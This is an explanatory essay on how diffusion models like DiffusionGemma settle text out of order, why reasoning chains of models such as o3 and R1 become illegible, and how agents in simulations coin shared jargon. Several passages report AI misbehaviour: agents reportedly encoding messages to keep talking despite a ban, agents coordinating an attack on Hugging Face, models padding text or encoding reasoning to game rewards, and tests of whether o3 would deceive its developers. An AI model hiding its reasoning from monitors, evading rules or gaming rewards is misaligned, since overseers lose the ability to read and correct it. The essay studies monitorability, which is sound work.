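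The test for a match was loose. It allowed 21 positions and the 50 nearest neighbours of each final token, so up to about 1,070 tokens could count. That is 0.4% of the vocabulary, but a comma or "the" would often match something nearby by chance. When the researchers kept the top eight tokens instead, many in the later rounds fitted no category. By then the model was nearly certain of one token, and the other seven were probably noise, though Engels and colleagues couldn't rule out that they carried some reasoning.

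The researchers also checked whether a second model could work out from DiffusionGemma's written reasoning and answers what had influenced it, such as a hint in the question. The second model did about as well as it did with Gemma 4. But these responses ran over many blocks, and DiffusionGemma reasons in order from one block to the next, like other models, so the result is little evidence about reasoning that fits inside one block.

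### Reasoning out of order

To see what happens inside a block, Engels and colleagues displayed the most likely tokens at each position after every round. They only observed these runs, so the cases show when something appeared but not what caused it.

In the simplest case, the model predicts roughly how long its answer will be before it settles most of the words. When the prompt was "Explain how photosynthesis works, in 2 sentences", the model gave every position beyond the 55th a probability near 1 of being empty after one round, while most of the words were still uncertain. The final answer was 50 tokens long. If pᵢ is the probability that position i is empty, the expected length is the sum of 1 − pᵢ over the whole canvas. For example, if the first 48 positions certainly contain text, the next four each have a 50% chance of being empty, and the rest are certainly empty, the expected length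 is 50.

When the researchers varied the number of sentences they asked for, the estimate after the first round followed the final length closely, and two rounds later it was almost exact. This is less strange than it looks, because people also have a rough idea of how long two sentences will be before they choose the words.

In another run, the researchers asked "How many square numbers are there between 400 and 800?" and told the model to give its answer before its reasoning. At step 3, the model gave about equal probability to a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and 12 was the most likely two-digit answer. A second digit would push every later word one place to the right, so the canvas held two overlapping versions of the same text. The researchers call this sequence smearing.

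At the next step the model's leading answer was 9. It then filled in the square roots of the two limits, and over three rounds the answer changed to 8, with much higher confidence. The correct answer is 8, because only the squares of 21 to 28 lie between 400 and 800, though it would be 9 if 400 itself counted.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma on a similar case. Both had to evaluate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and state the result first. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps, reached −25 and added a correction. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 and then to −25, and finished in five rounds. Its user saw only the right answer and a tidy explanation.

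When Gemma prints an answer above its working, the answer can't have depended on that working. DiffusionGemma's answer could have, and the timing suggests that it did, though the answer might have improved with a few more rounds anyway. Researchers could check by preventing the answer's position from attending to the working and seeing whether the mistake remains.

Sometimes the model becomes confident in a wrong answer and the words around it before it finishes the reasoning, and then doesn't correct the mistake. This is common when a correction would shift every word after it.

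The researchers found that the model wrote code from the middle outwards on many coding prompts. When they asked for a Python function that finds the longest contiguous subarray in a list of integers, the model began with the function's name and the markers around the code, then wrote the main loop. Last, it filled in the comments and the variables that track the result, although they come earlier in the function. Programmers also sketch the main logic first and go back to declare variables, but their edits leave no history unless someone records them.

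Sometimes the model chooses a word before its position. While it was writing a function to classify sequences of balanced brackets, the word "bracket" was likely at a cluster of neighbouring positions before it settled into its final ones. Line breaks spread out in the same way. This spreading, called token smearing, did not occur when the model continued a Collatz sequence, in which an even number is followed by half its value and an odd number by three times its value plus one, because the model couldn't predict more than one number ahead.

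The last case matters most to anyone who relies on the finished text. The researchers gave the model a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term depends on earlier ones, and told it to replace any 3 in the units digit with "Gold". In the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, 5, 8, 13, 21 would become 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. DiffusionGemma often wrote the 3 first, worked out the following terms, and changed the 3 to "Gold" once those terms were stable. Sometimes "Gold" never became the most likely token, and the 3 stayed.

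Engels and colleagues describe the 3 as causally necessary. Adding 8 and 1Gold does require knowing the value of Gold, but the model could have kept that value in its activations and written the 3 only because 3 is the usual continuation. Changing the 3 to a 4 partway through and checking whether the next terms change would settle whether the written 3 is necessary. The researchers list this kind of intervention between rounds as future work.

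They also don't know how often any of these behaviours occur, or whether later diffusion models will share them. They looked for a canvas that held two different arguments at once but found no convincing evidence of one. The two versions in the squares example differed mainly in spacing. That is still more than Wu and colleagues found with soft tokens, where the less likely continuation faded within a single pass.

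### When one step needs another

*Beyond Surface Reasoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier diffusion models used their freedom to write in any order more on simple problems than on hard ones, the reverse of what might be expected. Given x² + 2x + 1 = 0, a model might produce the first step of the quadratic formula and the solution, x = −1, within the same few rounds, then fill in the rest. On simple problems, over 47% of answers appeared in the first 30% of the rounds, while on hard ones the models worked nearly from left to right and the answers came late.

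In the easy case the model may not have used the formula. The equation is (x + 1)² = 0, so a model that recognises the square can read off the answer.

Chen and colleagues attribute the change to uncertainty. If step 5 depends on step 4, a model that hasn't done step 4 must spread its probability over many versions of step 5. A program that keeps only high-probability tokens will then leave step 5 blank until step 4 is filled in, so the text fills up in order.

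They also found that prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning, which usually help ordinary models, made these models perform worse. One such prompt lowered LLaDA-8B's score on a set of arithmetic word problems from 48.0% to 35.6%. A prompt that encouraged it to handle parts of the problem together raised its score to 55.7%.

Cutting the number of rounds also lowered accuracy, by over 10% when a model wrote about 80 tokens in 64 rounds and by about 40% when it used 32. The researchers concluded that a diffusion model needs at least as many rounds as tokens to reason well, which would cancel most of the benefit of writing in parallel.

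DiffusionGemma shows that this was a limit of those models, not a general rule. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school pupils, it wrote an average of 6,445 tokens per problem in about 391 forward passes and got 69.1% right. A second stage of training had taught it to reach good answers in fewer rounds. It still needs more rounds for harder work, about 9 per block for school arithmetic and about 17 for competitive programming.

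Parallel writing still conflicts with sequential problems, though. DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time with the same weights, so the two methods can be compared within a single model. All scores are percentages from runs with written reasoning.

| Test | DiffusionGemma, in blocks | DiffusionGemma, token by token | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
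| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |

Writing in blocks barely lowers scores on easy arithmetic but lowers them by 15 points on competition mathematics. This fits the idea that it does the most harm to long chains of dependent steps, but the drop may have other causes. The weights come from a model that had learned to write token by token and had far less practice with blocks. The training for speed also shortened the model's answers, so it may have lost some of the benefit of longer reasoning.

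Whether every reasoner must fall back to this order depends on what "order" means. A Collatz sequence that starts at 7 continues with 22, 11, 34 and 17. Nobody knows a general shortcut to a distant term, so a person, a transformer and a heptapod would all have to find 22 before 11. A network might take several of these steps in one round, but it would still take them one after another. Other problems only look sequential. The 64 rearrangements of cups seemed to need 64 steps, but combining them in pairs takes fewer rounds.

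When one step of a calculation depends on another, a model has to work them out in that order, but it can write them down in any order. A diffusion model could put 17 at the end of the canvas before it wrote 22 at the beginning, provided it had already worked out both. In the squares example, the answer came first on the page but was the last part to settle, as dependence would require. In most training text, premises come before conclusions, so the order of the words matches the order of the reasoning. A diffusion model that works from left to right on a hard problem may therefore be following the logic of the problem or a habit learned from text.

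Column addition could distinguish between these explanations, because carrying starts at the right and each digit can depend on the digits to its right. If a diffusion model settled the last digit of a long sum first, it would be following that dependence. But it might instead use another method, as Claude did with 36 + 59.

The steps in solving a Sudoku depend on each other but don't follow reading order, since a digit in the bottom row can determine one in the top row. DiffusionGemma solved none of the puzzles at first. After training on Sudoku, it solved 84.4% of them, and the average number of rounds fell from about 41 to 11. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives no score for Gemma 4 after the same training, so the result doesn't show how much the freedom to write in any order contributed.

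A tendency to solve hard problems in order is weak evidence that a machine thinks like a person, because any system without a shortcut would do the same. Cases are more informative when the parts can be written in several orders, as in code or JSON, and the model chooses one that a human writer wouldn't.

### Signs in the finished text

If diffusion models had a recognisable style, a reader could at least tell that the words hadn't been written in order. Tarım and Onan (2025) looked for such a style in *Can You Detect the Difference?*, which they call the first systematic comparison of its kind. They had two models of similar size, the diffusion model LLaDA and the ordinary model LLaMA, rephrase 500 abstracts of scientific papers and write new abstracts from the titles alone.

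One measure was perplexity, which is low when another language model, here GPT-2, can easily predict the text. Many AI text detectors rely on it. The averages were as follows.

| Task | Human abstracts | LLaMA | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing an abstract | 43.0 | 18.4 | 44.6 |
| Writing one from its title | 43.0 | 25.3 | 17.3 |

The diffusion model, LLaDA, produced text that looked human when it rephrased existing writing, while the ordinary model's text looked predictable. But LLaDA was the more predictable one when the models wrote freely. Because the difference reverses with the task, it can't identify how a text was produced. LLaDA's rephrasings also stayed closer to the wording of the originals, so they may have looked human because people had written much of them.

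Tarım and Onan conclude that diffusion text is harder to detect in both tasks, but their figures for free writing don't support this. LLaDA varied its sentence length less than LLaMA did, and was further from the human abstracts on that measure. The two models also had different training data, and both are small and old. DiffusionGemma would allow a better test, because the same weights can respond to the same prompts both in blocks and token by token.

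A model that draws several words at once could make mistakes particular to that method. For example, if it were choosing between "I'll stay home" and "I'll go out", it might write "I'll stay out". This would resemble the human slip "swip chick", in which two candidates for one position merged. But an ordinary model can also write "stay out" by drawing an unlikely word. DiffusionGemma occasionally gets stuck repeating a word, as in "the the the", which its developers attribute to using so few rounds. Ordinary models can also get stuck in loops.

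DiffusionGemma's finished text reveals less than an ordinary model's in one respect, because it doesn't show the guesses that were replaced along the way. Gemma's −1 stayed on the page above its correction, while DiffusionGemma's −1 and −15 disappeared, as did the 3 beneath "Gold". Anyone who runs DiffusionGemma can save the canvas and the likeliest tokens after every round, much as Louise Banks could film the heptapods' strokes. Engels and colleagues suggest giving these intermediate guesses to the systems that monitor a model, although a monitor would then have to read many drafts of every block, which would take much more computation.

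## When a model's written reasoning stops reading like human language

An ordinary language model writes out its reasoning, but people can't always understand it. During tests of whether OpenAI's reasoning model o3 would deceive its developers, its chain of thought included the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning about science puzzles as in ordinary human text.

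Other oddities are milder. o3 sometimes called the people who might read its reasoning "watchers". GPT-5 wrote blocks of dots, and a reader of published samples found exactly 16 dots in nearly every block. GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, mixed words in non-Latin scripts into its English. These words made up 0.55% of its reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that they often made sense in context.

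Reinforcement learning on outcomes doesn't grade the wording of a model's reasoning, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that the reasoning may become harder to read as companies use more computing power for this training.

### Fourteen models and a faulty server

Arun Jose tried to measure how common such text is. In 2025 he gave 14 models graduate-level science questions without the multiple-choice options, and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, score how hard each chain of thought was to follow. Ten were reasoning models: six versions of Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, and Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3. All except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning and then returned to clear English for the answer.

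DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1, almost never wrote illegibly, so Jose attributed the change to reinforcement learning. Most chains of thought began clearly and became harder to read. Harder questions produced less legible chains, even after he adjusted for length.

An illegible chain of thought may still contain all the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility (how well a typical person can follow the text) separately from coverage (whether the text includes every step the model needed). A chain in Chinese that answers an English question could score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage.

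R1's weights are public, so many companies run the model on their own servers. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist suspected that Jose had used a company whose copy of R1 was badly configured, and reran his code through another company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No chain scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported that 29.4% scored above 7. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8% overall and from 78% to 48% on the questions that had produced the worst gibberish.

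Jose accepted that faulty servers had contaminated his results. He thought they had affected the Qwen models' results less, though he wasn't confident. He also accepted that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. The grader had also scored some difficult but readable passages worse than they deserved.

One of the R1 chains in Jose's study contained the words "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". This looks far more alien than anything in the heptapods' speech, but it probably came from a configuration mistake. Researchers had to run the same model somewhere else to learn this, because they couldn't tell from the sentence alone.

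A faulty server doesn't explain o3, which OpenAI runs itself. nostalgebraist also considers its repeated, recognisable vocabulary quite different from R1's random-looking mixture.

Claude's readable chains are also hard to interpret. Anthropic directly rewarded or penalised the reasoning of earlier Claude models, and later ones began their training on those models' chains, so their clear English may reflect that pressure and doesn't show what outcome training does without it. Newer versions show signs of drift too. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, a blog post that quotes Anthropic's observations from reinforcement learning, describes Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model (Anthropic, 2026), as "seemingly inventing their own internal language".

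### Why the words might change

Efficiency is the explanation that most worries safety researchers. A model might give a familiar word a special sense, as o3 did with "watchers", then do the same with more words until it had a compact language of its own. 1a3orn points out that if this is happening, deleting those words should hurt performance badly, because the model would be using them to reason.

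The strange words could instead be leftovers that training rewarded by accident. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and two succeed. GRPO, a common training method, gives a right answer 1 point and a wrong one 0, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Here the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.49, so the scores are

right attempt: (1 − 0.4) / 0.49 ≈ +1.22

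wrong attempt: (0 − 0.4) / 0.49 ≈ −0.82

Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score. If "marinade" appeared in only one attempt, and that attempt was right, training would make the word more likely, along with the step that solved the problem. If it appeared once in each of the five attempts, the two positive scores and three negative ones would cancel out. A useless word therefore persists only if it appears in right attempts by chance or tends to occur alongside good reasoning. Deleting it should make little difference.

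1a3orn also suggests that strange words might help a model get unstuck, as taking a walk can help a person. A model that keeps repeating a failed approach can't stop producing tokens, but a long run of irrelevant ones might weaken the influence of what it wrote before. In one chain, o3 repeated "vantage" and "disclaim" many times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", decided to step back and then went on with the task. If so, strange words should come in large blocks, and deleting them should make the model do somewhat worse. They should also be rarer in models that can use tools, which have other ways to change the subject.

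Models might also drift away from English because no one corrects them, as the language of an isolated island changes over centuries. The changed words can still carry meaning, so deleting them could lower performance, but replacing them with ordinary English should not. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, its performance fell slightly. Other researchers found that forcing reasoning models to write in a particular script could improve accuracy, so restricting a model's language doesn't always make it perform worse.

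Strange text could also come from two learned habits interfering with each other, just as people struggle to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour. If so, it should appear mostly on unfamiliar combinations of tasks.

If the model were using strange words to hide its reasoning, we would expect more of them when a human is likely to be checking. But it used "marinade" less often on tests of its alignment than on the science puzzles, though still 6,943 times as often as in human text. 1a3orn sees no way for concealment to develop unless training responds to the content of the reasoning. Training that does respond to it can produce concealment. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites an experiment by McCarthy and colleagues in which penalising particular strings led a model to encode its reasoning.

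All these explanations are compatible with ordinary thinking. If the strange words expressed concepts that people lack, each one should recur in a consistent role, and even a long translation should lose some of its meaning. The strange reasoning should also solve problems that readable reasoning doesn't.

| Explanation | Effect of deleting the strange words | Effect of rewriting them in plain English |
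|---|---|---|
| Efficient shorthand | Large loss | Similar accuracy, but a longer text |
| Uncorrected drift | Loss if the words carry meaning | None |
| Rewarded leftovers | Little or none | None |
| Concepts people lack | Large loss | Loss, however long the text |

More than one explanation may apply to the same word. 1a3orn suggests that a word could begin as a leftover, then help the model break out of a loop, and later acquire a meaning.

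### Trying to produce strange reasoning

Researchers ran controlled experiments on two small models derived from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, to see which training pressures would make their reasoning strange.

One pressure was sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. A token with probability p at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to p^(1/T) at temperature T. If "stay" has a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1 and "marinade" has 0.01, "stay" is 60 times as likely. At temperature 1.5, it is only about 15 times as likely.

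Researchers trained the smaller model on school arithmetic at temperature 1.5, with an extra reward for varied output. It wrote more and more stray words, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", while its accuracy stayed the same or rose. The stray words appeared between clear reasoning steps, and the model seems to have learned to ignore them. At temperature 1.3, or without the extra reward, it wrote few stray words or none.

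The same words turned up in training runs that began from different random numbers. If luck alone decided which words training rewarded, each run should have produced its own set. The original model probably already tended to use these words.

Charging for length should bring out a shorthand if models readily invent one. The researchers gave the larger model a target length and this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.002 × |target − length|

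The researchers never obtained a compact code that worked. With a target of 10 tokens, the model used about 270, took a 0.52-point penalty, and got 86.5% of problems right, compared with 88.8% when the target was 500. After longer training with a target of 50, it mostly stopped calculating and adjusted its text to exactly 50 tokens. When the researchers lowered the target gradually, average length fell to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text was still generally readable.

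Researchers also rewarded models for writing text that the original version was unlikely to produce. The models often solved the problem in plain English and then added hundreds of punctuation marks, which earned the reward without affecting the solution. When the sampling temperature during training was 0.3, the models' reasoning could remain fully legible.

In a separate project, a developer rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for reasoning for about 1,000 tokens, and it began to ramble in half-connected phrases. The questions were about future events, and more reasoning hadn't helped answer them, so the model was probably padding to reach the rewarded length. The developer deleted the logs, so this is little more than an anecdote.

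These experiments suggest that the stray words are more likely to be leftovers or padding than an efficient language. But the models were small and their training was short compared with o3's. A larger model that kept producing stray words through long enough training might learn to use them.

### Shorthand that saves no tokens

The reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2 looks more like the beginning of an efficient code, and its developers penalised long chains of reasoning. In a later essay, 1a3orn gave the model puzzles about the order of events named after animals. It began in nearly complete sentences, but later dropped verbs and spaces, shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", and occasionally wrote a Chinese phrase.

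The abbreviations have fewer letters than the full words, but they don't save the model any tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two. "Cat" and "Ct" are both one. A passage of the model's shorthand took 92 tokens, but only 89 after 1a3orn restored the full words. A code that had developed to save tokens would be unlikely to use more of them, so the model was probably imitating the way people abbreviate.

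A spelling mistake in one of the Chinese phrases supports this. The model wrote 也不知到, which makes no sense, instead of 也不知道, roughly "also don't know". Both final characters are pronounced *dào*, so people who type Chinese phonetically can easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't type, so it most likely learned the mistake from text that people had written in a hurry. The mistake is evidence of where the words came from, but not of the order in which the model prepared them.

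Critics replied that this leaves out o3. Bronson Schoen, who worked on the research in which many of o3's chains appeared, thinks outcome training tends to shift the meanings of words unless developers prevent it. He compares the result to his own quick notes, which are in English but would probably be unreadable to anyone else. On this view, a chain could become useless to a monitor even if it contained no new concepts.

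Schoen also reports that o3's long repetitions of words like "disclaim" appeared mostly after safety training, which followed the training on problems with checkable answers. Before the safety training, o3's reasoning already used words in new senses but had far fewer of these repetitions. The passages that look most alien may therefore reveal little about how o3 learned to solve problems.

nostalgebraist has seen nothing from other companies' models as strange as o3, even from more capable ones. High ability clearly doesn't require such language. Schoen's answer is that outsiders rarely know how much those companies trained their models to write clearly. The same uncertainty affects both sides, since a readable chain could come from good training on outcomes or from extra training on style.

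### Deleting, rewriting and exchanging the text

To test whether QwQ used its illegible reasoning, Jose cut each chain of thought where it became illegible and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53%.

The cut removed any sensible reasoning that came after the gibberish, so this result doesn't establish that the gibberish itself was useful. One critic imagined a model adding 43, 29, 86 and 12. The model writes that 43 + 29 is 72, then "marinade marinade", then that 72 + 86 is 158, and finally that 158 + 12 is 170. A cut at the first "marinade" would remove the remaining sums and ruin the answer, even if the word did nothing. Jose repeated the test with sections of 500 characters instead of 5,000 and got similar results. Smaller sections locate the start of the gibberish more precisely, but the method still discards everything after it.

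He also sampled 100 QwQ responses to each question and compared the legibility of each chain with whether its answer was right. The average correlation was 0.061, so in a simple linear comparison, legibility would account for less than 0.4% of the variation in correctness. The clearer chains did better on some questions and the stranger ones on others. Overall, the stranger chains were not more accurate, though they should have been if QwQ had found a more powerful way to think.

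Another researcher gave QwQ complete reasoning chains and had it answer from them. Less legible chains led to more correct answers, but the advantage disappeared after he controlled for length. They may have helped only because they were longer and so contained more reasoning of every kind.

Deleting single words would be more precise than cutting off the rest of a chain, but it requires knowing which words matter, and Jose found that hard even for capable models. When he asked a version of Claude to explain an illegible passage that contained the final answer, "three", Claude said only that it was confused.

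Any edit also gives the model text unlike what it normally writes, which can itself reduce accuracy. Researchers can avoid this by rewriting many chains in plain language and training a model on the new versions. Jose mentions earlier work in which training on paraphrased reasoning reduced performance by only about 3 to 4%, but the original chains weren't as strange as o3's. The critic with the "marinade" example was 90% confident that removing the gibberish and retraining the models in Jose's study would reduce performance by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger loss for chains as strange as o3's. He had planned the experiment but never ran it.

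Researchers could also insert a strange passage from one model's reasoning into the reasoning of another company's model and check whether the second model's answers improve. If they do, the passage must carry information in a form both models can use, probably through the usual meanings of its words. If the passage helps only the original model, it might contain a private code, or it might just be the kind of text that model is used to. Training the second model on many such passages could help distinguish these two explanations, because the model should be able to learn a code with stable meanings.

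QwQ's results give no sign of a better language, and DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand comes from people. The decisive experiments on o3 would need its weights or a large collection of its raw chains of thought, which only OpenAI has.

### Whether the text is thought at all

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues argued in 2025 that people shouldn't treat intermediate tokens (the text a model produces before its answer) as thoughts, however readable they are. Much of this debate assumes the opposite. Training keeps whatever text tends to come before right answers, and that text may resemble a person thinking aloud only in style.

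Their evidence comes from small transformers that learned to find routes through mazes. The researchers used the step-by-step records of a standard search algorithm as chains of thought. The models often wrote an invalid record and still found a correct route. The researchers then paired each maze with the record of a different maze and trained new models on the mismatched pairs. These models did about as well as the first ones, and better on some unfamiliar mazes.

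If the records had worked as reasoning, records about the wrong maze should have hurt the model's performance. They may have helped as filler tokens do, by giving the network more positions at which to compute.

The same mismatch occurs in simple mathematics. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems, though the model had no monitor to evade. Training doesn't necessarily strengthen the link between reasoning and answer either. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied the early stages of reinforcement learning, when chains of thought sometimes become more informative. They attribute most of the gain to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, and the models didn't come to rely more on what they had written.

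Even if all of this is true, a chain of thought can still be useful evidence, much like a shopper's sums on an envelope. The sums aren't her thoughts, but if someone secretly changes a 6 to an 8 and her total goes up by 2, she was using them. When a problem has enough steps that depend on earlier ones, a model has to write some of them down. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues in which models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks that required written reasoning.

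The maze models are also an extreme case. They learned only from mazes and search records, so the words in those records had no other meaning for them. A model pretrained on human text has learned what usually follows "therefore", and the word can affect what it computes next, so the mismatched records are weaker evidence about o3 than about the maze models.

Kambhampati's warning still holds for text that nobody has tested by intervention. It applies equally to "marinade" and to a neat proof.

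### Dialects in simulated societies

Messages between agents, unlike a chain of thought, have to make sense to another system. In September 2026 the New York company Emergence published a report on eight simulated worlds, each of which began with ten agents. The agents managed resources, built tools and voted, for 16 days in most of the worlds. Seven worlds each used models from a single developer, and one used a mixture. The agents received no instructions to invent expressions and no reward for doing so.

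The agents invented many phrases. In one world, "cold hands" came to mean independent reviewers, and a Claude agent wrote that a paper ate three cold hands and got more honest each time. DeepSeek's agents called a program that made tools for the others a "forge-smith". In the world of the French company Mistral, ten agents used the phrase "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times over 16 days, or about 31 times per agent per day, as a warning that past actions stay on record.

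The Euronews headline that month, *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026), goes too far. Baronchelli, who has spent twenty years studying how groups come to share words, writes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) that nobody has shown that these agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations.

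The report's measure of clarity is the weakest part of its method. Other language models judged whether a technically trained observer could work out the general meaning of each message, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, a Russian-language article based on the full report. The judging models classed 40% of messages as unclear in Google's Gemini world, 35% in OpenAI's and 30% in Claude's. Gazzetta's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο*, a Greek news article, gives a range of 40% to 55% for the same three worlds. The Insider's figures are more credible because the article explains how the company produced them.

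Neither set of figures measures how many messages a person would still not understand after reading the earlier ones. Like most office jargon, "cold hands" is baffling alone but easy to understand once explained. A better test would give one group of human readers single messages and another group the full history. If only the group with the history understood the messages, the agents would have changed little besides their wording.

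Emergence also ran each world only once. One agent's early joke could spread and raise the share of unclear messages for the remaining days, so thousands of messages from one world count as one observation. The ranking of Gemini, OpenAI and Claude could easily change in a second run.

One reported episode looks more like hiding. According to Gazzetta, when a rule barred Claude agents from communicating with outsiders, they stopped using the word "contact" and encoded their messages to keep communicating in secret. People also replace words to evade censors, so even if the account is right, it shows a familiar kind of strategic behaviour. Avoiding the word could also have been a clumsy attempt to obey the rule. Comparing the agents' behaviour in a matching world without the rule would help to tell whether they were hiding or trying to obey.

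People or programs can come to share words without anyone planning it. Baronchelli and his colleagues modelled this in 2006 with the Naming Game. In its standard version, one agent gives another a name it has stored for an object. If the listener has also stored that name, both delete all their other names for the object. Otherwise, the listener adds the name to its own list. After enough meetings, the whole population uses one name. In 2015, Baronchelli and Damon Centola also saw people settle on shared names in an experiment that rewarded them for giving a face the same name as their partner did.

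In an experiment with four language models from two companies, small, committed groups could also shift everyone towards a new name (City St George's, *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*). Memory probably matters, since an agent can only adopt an expression that it can retrieve later. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory designs in a game where two agents must agree on a code using only the record of their past rounds. An earlier version of Emergence's platform gave each agent three kinds of lasting memory, which would help an expression survive.

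The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 developed conventions on their message board. They used "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to control who could do what, and some began to sign messages cryptographically after others had impersonated them. Baronchelli notes that the conventions helped the agents organise the attack but didn't cause it. Any English speaker can guess what "VETO" meant there, so even an ordinary vocabulary can help agents do something that nobody authorised.

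### Codes from networks that never learned a human language

Agents built on pretrained models start with human words. Facebook's 2017 negotiating chatbots also started with human dialogues, but when they practised with each other, the researchers rewarded them for making good deals and not for using good English. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) reported that the researchers had to adjust the model when its language departed from ours. The bots were still bargaining over how to divide items, so mostly their wording had changed.

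Networks that start with no language show more clearly what communication looks like without imitation. In 2019, Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of these networks. One network received a meaning and sent a string of symbols, and the other had to identify the meaning from the string. Some meanings came up much more often than others.

People tend to use short words for common things. These networks did the opposite and gave the most frequent meanings the longest messages. Suppose four meanings occur with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If their messages have lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3, the average length is

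0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75

With lengths of 3, 3, 2 and 1, it is 2.625, half as long again.

This reversal came from the lack of any penalty for long messages, and it gives no reason to think that the networks had unusual concepts. Human speakers need time and breath for every syllable. The sending network had no such limit, and the receiving network could tell longer messages apart more easily. When Chaabouni and colleagues penalized the sender for length, the networks developed a more efficient code.

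Invented codes can also resemble human languages. *AI learns languages in a similar way to humans*, from the University of Gothenburg, describes agents that played a communication game about colours. Each generation learned from the previous one's exchanges and then developed the language further. Their system of colour names was similar to those of human languages, although they had never encountered one. How people divide up colours may therefore depend less on having a human brain than on having to learn names and use them with others.

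OpenAI's early agents came closer to a difference in concepts. They had to refer to landmarks in a simple two-dimensional world, and the researchers expected them to do this by colour. *Learning to communicate* reports that some agents instead invented words for the "top-most" or "left-most" landmark. These words meant the same thing to every agent because they all shared one coordinate system.

Two people facing each other can't use "left" that way without first agreeing whose left they mean. Some human languages avoid the problem with fixed directions like north and south, so the agents' solution was within the range of human thought. When the researchers gave each agent its own point of view, with no shared coordinates, the agents switched to colour.

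## Comparing machine text, errors and effort with those of people

Linguists attribute some common features of human languages to the limits of their speakers, who have small short-term memories and need time and breath for every sound. Language models don't have these limits in the same form, so their text might differ from ours in these features.

### What human limits do to a language

Words that depend on each other tend to be close together. Linguists describe a sentence as a set of links, each joining a word to the one it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. A link's length is the difference between the two words' positions, and a sentence's dependency length is the sum of its link lengths. "Anna gave back the key that the neighbour lost" has a shorter dependency length than "Anna gave the key that the neighbour lost back" because "back" is next to "gave".

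| Link | "back" early | "back" late |
|---|---|---|
| gave – Anna | 1 | 1 |
| gave – back | 1 | 7 |
| gave – key | 3 | 2 |
| key – the | 1 | 1 |
| key – lost | 4 | 4 |
| lost – that | 3 | 3 |
| lost – neighbour | 1 | 1 |
| neighbour – the | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 20 |

The second version sounds awkward, probably because the reader has to remember "gave" for seven words before "back" completes it. If Anna gives back only "the key", the totals are 6 and 7, and both orders sound fine.

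In 2015 Richard Futrell, Kyle Mahowald and Edward Gibson looked for this tendency in 37 languages. They compared real sentences with random rearrangements that kept the same links between words, and the real sentences had shorter dependencies in every language. Limited memory is the usual explanation for the tendency, though *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (2026) treats its origin as an open question.

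Speakers seem to shorten common words to save effort, as when "refrigerator" became "fridge". The American linguist George Zipf proposed this explanation, which he called the principle of least effort. He also found that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the first.

Zipf's rank law is poor evidence about any mind, because random typing produces it too, as the psychologist George Miller pointed out in 1957. If a monkey hits 26 letter keys and a space bar equally often, the probability of a particular word of k letters is proportional to 1/27ᵏ. There are 26ᵏ words of that length, so their ranks are around 26ᵏ, and a word's frequency is almost exactly inversely proportional to its rank, as in Zipf's law. Short words are also the most common, although the monkey isn't saving any effort. Text from language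 models appears to follow Zipf's law as well, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), but this is almost no evidence about what kind of mind, if any, produced it.

### What a writer without those limits would do

A transformer's attention can reach a word seven positions back as directly as the previous word, so distance between related words should add little difficulty. It also needs one forward pass per token, regardless of how many letters the token has. If such systems developed a language among themselves, we might therefore expect the distances between related words to be nearly random and common words to be no shorter than rare ones. Networks that invented codes without a penalty for length gave their most common meanings the longest messages.

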